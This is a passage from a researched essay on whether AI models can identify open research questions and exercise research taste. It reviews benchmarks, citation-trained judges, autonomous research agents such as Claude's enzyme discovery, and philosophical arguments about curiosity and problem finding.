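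Small changes in wording had large effects. In one prompt, GPT-5.4 was told that expert reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and was asked which was novel. Removing the mention of reviewers changed its verdict on 56% of the pairs with AI-generated ideas and lowered its accuracy on them by 53 percentage points, to below chance. Two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, so this is strong evidence of unreliability even if some of the labels are mistaken.

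Giving the judges related papers helped less than one might expect. One judge correctly rated a combination of two concepts as novel, but after reading papers that presented each concept separately, it rated the combination unoriginal, a standard that would rule out almost all research. A newer model with unlimited web search still did worse than the best of the simpler judges and cost ten times as much.

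*Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. Its judge's novelty scores differed from individual experts' scores by 1.70 points on average, while experts' scores differed from each other's by 1.73. But experts disagree so much about research ideas that matching them is an easy standard to meet. The result also covers only one judge with one prompt, and Sternlicht and colleagues found that the prompt matters a great deal.

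Another problem with older collections of ideas is that newer models have probably seen the published papers in training. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) compared models with experts on 1,381 research ideas, and found that the models often reasoned like the experts without reaching accurate verdicts. Zyskind later tested newer models on a sample of these ideas, which came from conference submissions in 2022 and 2023. In their ordinary answers, the models said that 58% of the most novel ideas had already been studied, compared with 28% of the least novel. They may have remembered the most original papers best.

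Rating a question's novelty is also different from judging whether it is open. In another of Zyskind's tests, six models estimated the probability that someone had already studied a question, and gave higher estimates to answered questions than to open ones 84% of the time. Their novelty grades separated the same questions only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. It is therefore better to ask a model directly whether a question is open. Relying on one judge is still risky, since Kanke's two novelty checkers disagreed about how many proposals earlier work had covered.

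### What a reliable test would need

A test of gap finding should mix open questions with answered ones that look just as open. Ideally, the answered questions would have solutions that are hard to find, for example because they are in another language or use different terminology. The ten Erdős problems would have been ideal before the publicity. The test should also include incomplete questions and questions with false premises, so that a model can't do well by calling everything unusual a gap.

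Publication dates make the labels more reliable. Researchers could choose a recent month, give the model only the literature up to then, and use questions that later papers answered for the first time. The model's training would have to end before those papers appeared. This method favours questions that were answered quickly, so experts would also need to search for answers to a sample of questions that still seem open, and search again a year later.

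For each question, the model should give a probability that the question is open, a plain answer for a researcher, and a record of its searches. The probability can be graded with the Brier score, but without the plain answer and the search record, a model could score well and still give the kind of misleading answer that Astra gave. Human experts should do the same task. The history of the Erdős problems suggests that they may also miss many published answers.

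Finally, part of the test should let the model find the gaps itself. If researchers supply the questions, they measure only whether the model can check a gap that somebody else has noticed. The model should be free to report that a set of papers contains no gap worth pursuing, and the test should include some sets where experts agree that there is none.

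## Judging which problems are worth pursuing

Even a system that could identify every gap in a field would have to choose among them, because most gaps aren't worth filling. Research taste is the ability to make good research choices before anyone knows the outcome. It has two parts: strategic taste, which is for choosing problems, and experimental taste, which is for choosing experiments once the problem is set. A cancer researcher needs strategic taste to decide whether to study how a tumour spreads or why it resists a drug. If she chooses drug resistance, she needs experimental taste to decide which of twenty possible experiments to run first, and whether a disappointing result is a reason to stop.

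*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but tests only the last two. Evaluations typically leave out the choice of problem because different problems rarely have a common score like those often used to compare experiments on a fixed problem.

### More ideas than anyone can test

Choosing well matters more as ideas become easier to generate. In a September survey for *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found that AI saved scientists nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which went back into research. About 41% of the 637 scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the biggest question for policymakers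 and science funders is how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey recruited scientists from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. Codreanu also told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested, though he suspects many are worth considering. Their quality matters because a backlog of bad hypotheses does little harm if a laboratory can recognise them as bad.

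Scientists still do much of the choosing themselves. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it what to investigate, but when developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. A model's judgement can therefore influence research even when a person makes the final choice.

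Some simple arithmetic shows how much the quality of that judgement matters. Suppose 10 of 100 proposals are good. A judge who is right 60% of the time about both good and bad proposals will approve 6 good ones and 36 bad ones. Only 14% of the approved proposals are good, barely more than the 10% from picking at random. A judge who is right 80% of the time will approve 8 good ones and 18 bad ones, so 31% are good. In general, the share of approved proposals that are good is

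*gs* / (*gs* + (1 − *g*)*f*)

where *g* is the share of all proposals that are good, *s* is the share of good ones the judge approves, and *f* is the share of bad ones the judge approves.

A laboratory that can run 20 projects would end up with about three good ones using the first judge and six using the second. Generating 1,000 proposals of the same quality wouldn't help with the first judge, who would approve 420 of them, of which still only 14% would be good. A longer list helps only if the judge can also rank the approved proposals. It can even do harm if the extra proposals are worse. If they lower the share of good proposals from 10% to 5%, only 17% of those the second judge approves will be good.

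### Training a judge on citations

The most ambitious attempt to teach a model this kind of judgement uses citations. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to judge research and another to propose it.

They first made 720,341 pairs of papers from 2024 or earlier. The two papers in each pair were from the same narrow subject area and published around the same time, since older papers have had longer to collect citations and citation rates differ between fields. The more cited paper had to lead both by at least eight citations and by at least 30%.

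The judge was then trained to read the titles and abstracts of two papers, reason about them and predict which paper had more citations. It received a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. This reward is verifiable, but it measures how popular a paper became rather than whether it was right.

Finally, they used the judge to train the proposer, which read a highly cited paper from 2025 and wrote several follow-up ideas. The judge compared every idea with every other one, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won:

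r = *w* / (*G* − 1)

Here *w* is the number of wins and *G* is the number of ideas in the group. In a group of eight, an idea that beats five others gets 5/7, or about 0.71. Training then makes the proposer more likely to write the kinds of ideas that win, without anyone having to define what makes an idea good.

The larger judge, with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), was right about 83.1% of 904 pairs of papers from 2025, up from 71.7% before training. A correct prediction counted only if the judge picked the same paper when their order was reversed, so random guessing would score 25%. On a separate test with papers from the training period, the judge scored 82.7%, while GPT-5.4, which had no special training, scored 81.6%. GPT-5.4's training data may have shown which of those older papers became famous, so its score could partly reflect memory.

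The evidence for the proposer is weaker. Three other language models voted on which ideas had higher potential impact, and chose the trained 30-billion-parameter proposer's ideas over those from the same model before training in 81.5% of cases. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that hadn't been trained on citations, the proposer still won 73.0% of the time. With no improvement it would have won about half the time, so most of the improvement didn't depend on citations. The proposer may largely have learned to write the kind of proposal that language models rate highly.

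The trained proposer also won an average of 54.2% of comparisons against GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. But those three models were also the judges, and nobody carried out any of the ideas. In the Stanford studies, AI-generated ideas lost their advantage once researchers carried them out, so approval from judges who have seen only the proposals is not enough to show that an idea is worth pursuing. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest carrying out some of the ideas.

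### Does predicting citations mean recognising good problems?

A model that predicts citations has learned something about what a field values, but this differs from recognising a good problem in several ways. First, citations go to papers, which contain answers as well as questions. If an abstract reports that a new method halves the cost of training a model, it isn't hard to guess that researchers will cite the paper. Someone deciding whether to work on that problem knows only that halving the cost would be useful.

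The test pairs also leave out difficult choices. In each pair, the more cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, and in computer science and physics it had at least 32 more. A laboratory with a shortlist of ten reasonable ideas faces much closer comparisons, and the judge's accuracy on those could be far lower than 83%.

Tong and colleagues ran two tests that help answer the objection that the judge has only learned to recognise famous people or fashionable topics. In one test, both papers in a pair were linked to the same computer scientist, and in the other they were on similar topics. The training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so fame and topic can't explain all of the improvement.

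These tests still don't separate attention from value. The citation-trained judge correctly predicted which of two papers had received more attention online, such as on news sites and social media, for 86.3% of pairs. Tong and colleagues treat this as evidence that its judgement generalises, but it could also mean that the judge has learned to predict attention of any kind. Its 88.5% accuracy at predicting reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine learning conference, is more reassuring, but those pairs compared papers from the top tenth of submissions with papers from the bottom tenth.

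Citation counts may also favour problems that produce results quickly. The counts for the 2025 papers came from July 2026, so no paper had more than about a year and a half to gather citations. A judge trained on such counts would have had little reason to recommend Copernicus's model of the planets. It might also favour crowded topics, where many people can cite a paper but another attempt adds little. The work on biomedical chemistry suggests that researchers already take too few risks, so a system that accurately predicts what their field will reward could make this worse.

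*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) has some of the same difficulty because it starts from academic publications. It tests how well ten models judge papers on seven dimensions of scientific value, across six disciplines from physics to finance. Giving the models tools and a structured procedure generally improved their judgements, but the benefit depended on the model.

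### Learning from journals and from scientists

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to judging ideas by citations, which build up over years, depend partly on the author's connections and the journal's prestige, and aren't available to anyone deciding whether an idea deserves attention. They instead trained models to predict which of four journal tiers a paper was published in, using tiers that field experts had set, from exceptional to limited. The models saw only a short pitch with the research question and theoretical framing, without the methods or results, so their task was much closer to judging a problem than reading an abstract is.

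The best trained model for each field put 55.0% to 85.5% of pitches in the right tier, with the lowest score in public administration and the highest in psychology. Guessing would get 25%. In management, Gong and colleagues also tested 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who scored 36.2% on average individually and 41.6% by majority vote. The best trained model scored 59.2%, and 11 leading models from March 2026 averaged 31.1%.

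That doesn't show that the trained model has better taste than editors. It had trained on 4,479 examples from management journals, and the task was to predict the journal's tier. An editor who correctly judged a paper in a top journal to be weak would lose a point. The model could also have learned which theories and writing styles top journals prefer. When Gong and colleagues shortened the pitches and removed much of the framing, their trained version of GPT-4.1 fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. At least the smaller model seems to have relied heavily on the wording or detail of the full pitches.

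The 31% figure also understates how well the leading models judged pitches. Asked which of two pitches came from the higher tier, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the trained GPT-4.1. The leading models could apparently compare pitches reasonably well but not locate the boundaries between tiers. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest tier. A laboratory choosing between its own ideas mostly needs to know which is better, so the pairwise result is more relevant.

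The most practical finding may be that the trained models' confidence indicated how likely they were to be right. Across the eight fields, they were right about 94.6% of the pitches in the tenth they were most confident about. A funder willing to copy the journals' preferences could use such a model to sort the clearest cases and leave the rest to people.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 6,749 scientists rate hypotheses that models had generated from the central puzzle of the scientists' own papers. Three model judges then rated the same hypotheses, and none of them had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. That is weak, but individual experts disagree so much that even a perfect judge wouldn't get close to 1.

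Bao and colleagues then trained a small model on the scientists' ratings. In biology, it predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher in 69% of pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability of being true. For comparison, they cite conference reviewers, who agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. The tasks are too different for this to show that the model beats human agreement, but the ratings do contain a pattern that a model can learn.

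Some of that pattern may not be worth copying. Scientists gave more than twice as much weight to whether they thought an idea was probably true as to its novelty when judging whether they would adopt it, and they preferred ideas that resembled their own. According to Gamble, nearly half of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues already said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. A judge trained on scientists' willingness to adopt ideas could strengthen this tendency.

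### Models that approve too much

A judge also has to be willing to reject proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise a badly designed study before anyone runs it. It uses 1,099 proposals extracted from papers submitted to ICLR, without their results. The labels come from the reviewers' soundness scores, where soundness means whether the proposed experiments could properly test the hypothesis. A proposal might fail because it compares a new method with the wrong alternatives, or lets test data leak into training.

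With ordinary instructions, 12 models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals on average, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. Average approval fell to 19.9% for unsound proposals, but also to 36.2% for sound ones. With the strict instructions, GPT-5.4 approved none of the 641 sound proposals.

The formula from earlier shows what these rates would mean for a pool with 10 sound proposals and 90 unsound ones:

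| Judge | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Share of approved that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, ordinary instructions | 9.2 | 66.6 | 12% |
| Average of 12 models, strict instructions | 3.6 | 17.9 | 17% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary instructions | 7.5 | 31.9 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict instructions | 6.6 | 25.0 | 21% |

The best of these is still well below the 31% from a judge who is right 80% of the time about each kind. With ordinary instructions, an average model is barely better than no judge. Strict instructions mostly change how often a model's answer is yes, and only slightly improve its ability to tell the two kinds apart.

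The reviewers had read the whole paper, so some of their low scores may reflect problems that only the results revealed. To check, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. The tendency to approve is therefore real, at least in these models, which are all from early 2026 or before.

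Rejecting unsound proposals is only a first filter. A study can be perfectly designed to answer a question that isn't worth funding, such as whether people who own umbrellas type faster. Judging soundness is mostly a matter of experimental taste, so a model that learned to do it perfectly could still be bad at choosing problems.

### Models against experts at choosing experiments

The best test of experimental taste measures results rather than opinions. In October, Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models and 24 human experts on eight tasks from AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model on. At least two experts worked on each task. The models and experts could each use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful AI chip.

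To separate taste from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn didn't let the contestants write any code. Instead, the contestants described an experiment to another agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, which ran it and reported the result. They then chose the next experiment. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task was the standard for comparison.

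The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

M = *C*(expert) / *C*(model)

If the expert's best score takes 40 hours of computing and the model matches it after 20, the multiplier is 2. In this sense, the model has twice the expert's experimental taste.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's pay. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

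The models' final scores relative to the experts' are improving more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no recent acceleration. The rapid trend therefore mostly means that models need less computing to reach a good result.

Jaffe and Sherburn also found weaknesses in how models interpret results. The best human experts first measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. On a longer project, a researcher who makes this mistake could spend months following up an effect that doesn't exist.

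The models seldom needed original ideas. Another model classified 540 of their final submissions and found none with a major component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions didn't contain one either. Most of the better work from both groups combined known methods, which may be the best way to do well in 40 hours.

A larger limitation is that every task came with a problem and a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks to see how much this mattered. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The experts never tried this harder version, so we don't know whether people would have coped better. Even with the scoring hidden, somebody had already decided what to improve. Jaffe and Sherburn say they don't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving.

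Anthropic's study of next steps used real research instead of set tasks, but its results are harder to interpret. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the comparisons where the researcher had gone in the wrong direction, while models won only about 20% of those where the researcher had chosen a strong next step.

We can combine these results to estimate when it would make sense to prefer the model's suggestion. If the researcher is about to go astray in a share *w* of moments, the model's suggestion is better in

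0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*)

of them. This is above one half only if *w* is more than 68%. Few researchers go wrong that often, so someone who always followed the model would probably do worse. The model could still be very useful if the researcher, or the model itself, can tell when the current direction is a mistake.

Nobody tried the models' suggestions, either. The judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out but could only guess how the models' suggestions would have turned out. When the researcher's choice went badly, almost any sensible alternative might look better.

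### Does one kind of taste lead to the other?

Models now seem to match or beat good researchers at choosing experiments on some well-defined problems. If the ability to choose problems improves along with the ability to choose experiments, models may soon be good at both.

One reason to expect AI systems that choose experiments well to also choose projects well is that both involve predicting results. A researcher who can foresee the outcome of an experiment, or of a whole project, can skip it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and making the most accurate prediction possible, and newer models generally did better.

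Anthropic suggests that research taste may be like explaining why a joke is funny, which seemed beyond AI models until they became good at it. It also argues that day-to-day research is largely a series of decisions about what to do next, and that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If new problems usually appear this way, a model with good experimental taste would keep encountering them.

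An AI system that can predict an experiment's result may still be unable to judge whether the experiment is worth running. Kanke's agents predicted the results of their experiments more accurately than base rates would, but the proposals they preferred were no more likely than the others to be sound, valuable and new.

More reasoning also seems to improve models' taste in experiments but not their taste in problems. In the TasteVal tests, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier rose as it reasoned more about its experiments. When Gong and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to judge research pitches in eight fields, it put 31.2% in the right tier with extended reasoning and 32.3% with reasoning turned off. These are different models doing very different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if more reasoning doesn't help models choose problems, one of the main ways developers have improved models at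 other tasks may not work for this one.

Feedback is probably the most important difference between solving a given problem and choosing one. An experiment on a fixed problem can produce a score within hours, so developers can train a model on thousands of such experiments. A choice of problem may take years to show results, which are hard to compare with what another choice would have produced. Citations, journal tiers and expert ratings all arrive sooner, but each measures something other than how good the problem was. The same is true of TASTE, a test that compares models' choices between AI safety proposals with experts' preferences.

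Researchers disagree about whether AI systems are worse at choosing goals or choosing methods. Anthropic finds Claude weaker at choosing goals, while Zhong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about less capable models, though on doubtful evidence. Zhong and colleagues measured whether proposals resembled later papers, while Anthropic relied on how well Claude did its work. A model could easily improve on one measure without improving on the other.

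The boundary between the two kinds of taste also depends on the larger goal. A company that wants to train models more cheaply might choose between studying better data and studying better chips. Both projects will eventually affect the cost of training, so this choice, though it looks strategic, resembles one between two very long experiments. A biologist deciding whether to study how bacteria resist antibiotics or how they communicate has no common measure for comparing the two. Progress on experimental taste will probably help with the company's choice well before it helps with the biologist's.

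TasteVal's design could help test this directly. Researchers could give several models and human experts the same list of 50 problems, ask each to choose five, and then have one agent work on all 50. With the same agent throughout, differences in the results would come from the choice of problems, not from skill at solving them. At $282 per attempt, one attempt at each problem would cost about $14,000. The main difficulty would be comparing the value of good answers to different problems.

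## Whether AI can only solve problems that people set

Low scores for research taste may only mean that current models are bad at choosing problems. A stronger view is that AI systems will only ever be able to solve problems that people set. Three main arguments support this view, and another supports the opposite view, that systems good at solving problems will become good at finding them.

### People have set every problem so far

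The simplest argument that AI systems can't find problems is that people set the problem in every reported success. If AI systems could find problems, at least one success would have begun with a problem that a system found.

The most likely exceptions are systems that run whole studies. The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, goes from an idea to a finished paper. Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses for scientists to test. The Station is a simulated research community of AI agents. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found an unknown enzyme system in viruses.

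| System | What people supplied | What the system chose | Amount given |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, first version | A topic and working code for a small experiment | The idea, the experiments and the write-up | Slightly more than a topic |
| The AI Scientist, second version | The theme of a workshop | The same, plus its own code | Topic only |
| Co-Scientist | A research goal and any constraints | Hypotheses and ways to test them | Problem only |
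| The Station | A research question and the materials to study it | Narrower questions and experiments | Problem only |
| Enzyme search | A database and a type of system to look for | Where to look and which oddities to follow | Between problem and topic |

None of them started with only a field. But several had to find smaller problems within the one they received.

The second version of The AI Scientist came up with a research question within a theme that people had set. In 2025 its developers gave it the theme of a workshop on the difficulties of applying deep learning, then picked three of the papers it wrote and submitted them. The paper on that question scored well enough for acceptance. The first version was poor at recognising what was already known. Joeran Beel and colleagues found that it had presented micro-batching, a standard training technique, as a new idea.

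Co-Scientist's agents write hypotheses, criticise them and compare them in a tournament, then revise the best. In one trial, José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London asked it how a certain kind of mobile DNA had spread to so many species of bacteria. They had worked out the answer but not yet published it. Co-Scientist's top hypothesis matched their answer, that the DNA gets into new hosts by using the tails of many different viruses. But the biologists had found the problem themselves, when they noticed that the spread needed explaining.

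In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave the Station's agents broader questions. Six agents, built on models from three companies, chose their own directions, ran experiments and read one another's papers. They had no internet access or human help. In three tasks, the question came from a recent conference paper whose findings Du and Chung withheld from the agents. One question was whether a program that had learned to solve a box-pushing puzzle by trial and error forms plans, and how those plans guide it.

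Du and Chung divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts, and the Station's agents rediscovered 62.7% of them on average. The second version of The AI Scientist, given the same questions and materials, recovered 14.4% to 20.6%, depending on the model. The models may have been trained on some of these papers, since the one about planning dates from 2025. But memory can't explain much of the Station's success, because The AI Scientist ran on the same models and recovered at most 19.2% of the planning findings, while the Station recovered 75.8%.

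Another task had no source paper. It concerned how one language model can pick up a trait from another, such as a preference for cats, by training on number sequences the other wrote. The training adjusts a small add-on to the model, and the agents found that the trait passed on best when the add-on was of intermediate size, which another group had independently reported. The agents also found that training only the model's early layers could restore the trait when it had failed to pass on, which appears to be a new finding. However, Du and Chung had suggested some general directions, including how the effect depends on training settings.

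### The enzyme nobody asked about

The enzyme finding is the best candidate for an exception. In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic's team gave Claude a single brief to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Agents running Claude Mythos 5 then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, opening new tasks as they went. They scored 3,564 candidate families of partner proteins and left 19 reports for people to review.

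The discovery came from a side investigation, in which an agent reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". According to Constantin, the agent then counted the copies, looked for similar systems and checked published research before reporting the find. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a well-known gene-editing tool. Laboratory tests showed that the virus turns the repeats into distinct short RNAs, but nobody knows what the system does.

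*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, an Anthropic preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, points out that ordinary search programs look only for features chosen in advance. The agent found the repeats by reading the sequence directly. Much like Röntgen when he saw his screen glow, it noticed something odd, checked it, judged that it mattered and reported it. The agent had been told to find a new system, but the question of what the repeats are for came out of the search.

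People still made some of the most important choices. They picked reverse transcriptases, a promising place to look because in bacteria they often come with a partner protein and other RNAs. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He considers such systems very good at grunt work when experts direct them. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed that an agent given a broad direction had used its own judgement about what mattered in the data.

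Who found the system first is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished work describes essentially the same finding. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that researchers say they have studied these structures since 2022. Mestre's team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

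Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. He finds it more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the company implies. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the scientists' role as "only high-level direction". According to the New York Times, Anthropic said that Claude does not train on users' transcripts and that the company's biology team can't access them.

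What Claude had to go on matters more for this argument than whether Mestre was first. If Claude had no access to Mestre's work, the fact that he was first would count in Claude's favour, because Claude would have singled out something that specialists had thought worth years of study. If the work had somehow reached Claude, it might have been recalling the pattern. And if Anthropic's biologists had refined the brief over many earlier runs until it led Claude to the right kind of place, they would have done more of the problem finding than a single brief suggests. Outsiders can't yet check which of these happened, partly because Mestre's research is still unpublished.

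### What the record can prove

It is therefore true that people set the overall problem in all these cases. But that only shows that AI systems can't find problems if a success without a human-set problem would probably have appeared by now. Suppose *p* is the probability we gave the ability before looking at the record, and *d* is the chance that such a success would have appeared if the ability existed. After seeing none, the probability becomes

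*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

Starting from 50%, a *d* of 0.9 would reduce the probability to 9%, which is close to a refutation, but a *d* of 0.2 would reduce it only to 44%. The lower value seems more realistic because companies and scientists mostly use AI on problems they already want solved. Very few have given a system a field, a budget and several months to find its own problems.

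The argument also sets a standard that many human researchers wouldn't meet. Doctoral students often get their topic from a supervisor, and a laboratory's funding usually limits what it can study. We still credit researchers for the problems they find within those limits, so it would be odd not to credit an AI system for doing the same.

### No answer key for choosing problems

Another argument is that models can't learn to choose problems well because of how they are trained. Training with verifiable rewards teaches a model to do whatever an automatic check can score, and no automatic check can score the choice of a problem.

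This overlooks that models also learn from huge amounts of text and from people's ratings of their answers. They have learned to write clear explanations, although no program can check whether an explanation is clear. The text they train on includes many scientists' accounts of why they chose a problem or gave one up.

Developers can also train a model to judge research using citations, journal tiers or scientists' ratings, then use its judgments to reward another model. Self-play systems in mathematics already reward a model for posing statements that are hard to prove. These methods show that a model can learn to choose problems by some standard, but the standard may be a poor one.

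A project's eventual results might be a better standard, but they can take years to arrive. A single processor could run about 35,000 experiments of 45 minutes each, one after another, in the three years that one project might take. Learning from whole projects would be extremely slow unless a developer could run thousands of them at once.

Developers could avoid the wait by showing a model what a field knew in 2015, asking it to choose a problem, and rewarding it according to what work on that problem had produced by 2025. But there would be no result to reward if the model chose a problem that nobody had tried, and those may be the choices where it could help most.

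Du and Chung's method has the same limitation. The withheld findings provide a score for open-ended research, which a developer could use as a reward. But agents would then get no reward for a better discovery that the original paper had missed. To see what this score leaves out, Du and Chung asked one of the planning paper's authors to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that didn't overlap with the paper's findings. The author gave 18 of them only 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they focused on minor details. This is useful evidence of poor judgement, though it comes from one person, who had already decided what was interesting about the subject.

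The most serious objection to learned judges is that they reward fashion, and they could also create it. Suppose two topics are equally valuable and each has 50 existing papers. A judge scores topic A slightly higher, so 60 of 100 new researchers choose A and 40 choose B. If each writes a paper citing ten earlier papers on the same topic, A's existing papers get an average of 12 new citations each and B's get 8. These citations make the judge's scores look correct, and a new judge trained on them would score A higher by a wider margin.

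Something like this may already happen without a trained judge. Cohen's *Can AI Prompt Us to Ask New Questions?* (2026) quotes a large study by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, which found that AI tools increase individual scientists' impact but narrow the range of topics that science covers. Work that uses AI moves towards areas with the most data. Taste may still be learnable, but this finding suggests that developers would have to deliberately reward some exploration outside popular areas.

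### Curiosity and having something at stake

Some philosophers would object that a better reward still misses what makes people look for problems. In *How We Think* (1910), John Dewey argued that thinking starts with a felt difficulty. His example is a traveller who comes to a fork in an unfamiliar road, which is a problem because the traveller wants to get somewhere. Polanyi held in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that something is a problem only if it puzzles and worries someone.

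These ideas suggest that finding a problem requires curiosity or a stake in the answer, so AI systems that have neither can't find problems. But curiosity helps by making people stop at something odd, prefer it to easier work and stay with it when progress is slow, and a machine might do these things without being curious.

Researchers have been building artificial curiosity since the early 1990s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a program for improving its own predictions. In a simple version, the reward for spending time on something is

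r = *e*(before) − *e*(after)

where *e* is the program's prediction error. Suppose a program can watch television static, repeat a game it has mastered or try a new game. Static is unpredictable, so its error stays at 0.9 and it earns nothing. It also earns nothing from the old game, where its error stays at 0. In the new game, its error falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so it earns 0.3 and has a reason to continue. A program that earned a reward for error alone would watch static forever.

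KEKADA served one function of curiosity with a simple rule that gave priority to surprises. The Station adds ways to keep agents working on a question. A supervisor agent requires the others to submit a research proposal and stick to it for a set period. Each agent must also stop at regular intervals to answer questions about its work, such as whether human researchers would consider it important. One agent had been studying how the puzzle-playing program keeps track of walls, which has little to do with planning. After one of these pauses, it applied the same method to the boxes that the program has to move.

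When Du and Chung removed both features, the share of planning findings that the agents recovered fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. They ran each version only three times, but the result suggests that rules can supply some of the persistence that people get from caring about a problem. However, people made the rules and decided whose interests the agents should consider.

Artificial curiosity rewards a program for learning what is new to it, which may be useless or well known to everyone else. A program could earn rewards for months by learning the opening hours of museums across Europe. Dewey's traveller has a destination, so the fork in the road is more worth thinking about than a pretty stone beside it. Reducing prediction error doesn't give a program a similar way to judge which problems are worth thinking about.

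People could give an AI system a stake, for example by making it responsible for a hospital's infection rate over several years. The system would then have a practical reason to look for causes of infection, including ones nobody had mentioned. It is less clear that this would be a stake in Dewey's sense, because nothing bad would happen to the system if patients became ill, unless its designers arranged it.

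These experiments also don't show whether a system feels puzzled. Recul reports that the agent that found the viral repeats called the DNA "spectacular", but a model trained on human writing could produce that word without any feeling. Yoon and colleagues traced the agent's recognition of the pattern to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. That helps explain how it noticed the repeats, but not whether it cared about them. If a problem must by definition worry somebody, a system without feelings can't have one, but it might still write down questions that worry scientists.

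### Finding as a kind of solving

Herbert Simon thought that finding problems takes no separate ability from solving them. In *Scientific Discovery* (1987), Pat Langley, Simon and colleagues treated discovery, including finding problems, as ordinary problem solving. A solver uses rules of thumb to search through possible solutions, and a problem finder searches through possible problems in the same way. If so, AI systems that get better at search should also get better at finding problems.

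Their program BACON shows how far simple rules can go. If two quantities rise together, BACON calculates their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it calculates their product. It stops when a result is constant. Here is what happens when it starts with the distance *D* of three planets from the sun and the time *P* each takes to go round, both relative to Earth's:

| | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
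|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so BACON tries *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so BACON multiplies it by *D* to get *D*²/*P*. That product rises as *D*/*P* falls, so BACON multiplies it by *D*/*P* and reaches *D*³/*P*², which is constant. Johannes Kepler published this law in 1619.

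People gave BACON a goal, to find a relationship between these quantities, and a test of success, a column of constant values. Someone looking for a problem often has neither. They may not know that planetary distances are worth studying, and they have no similar test for whether a question is worth years of work.

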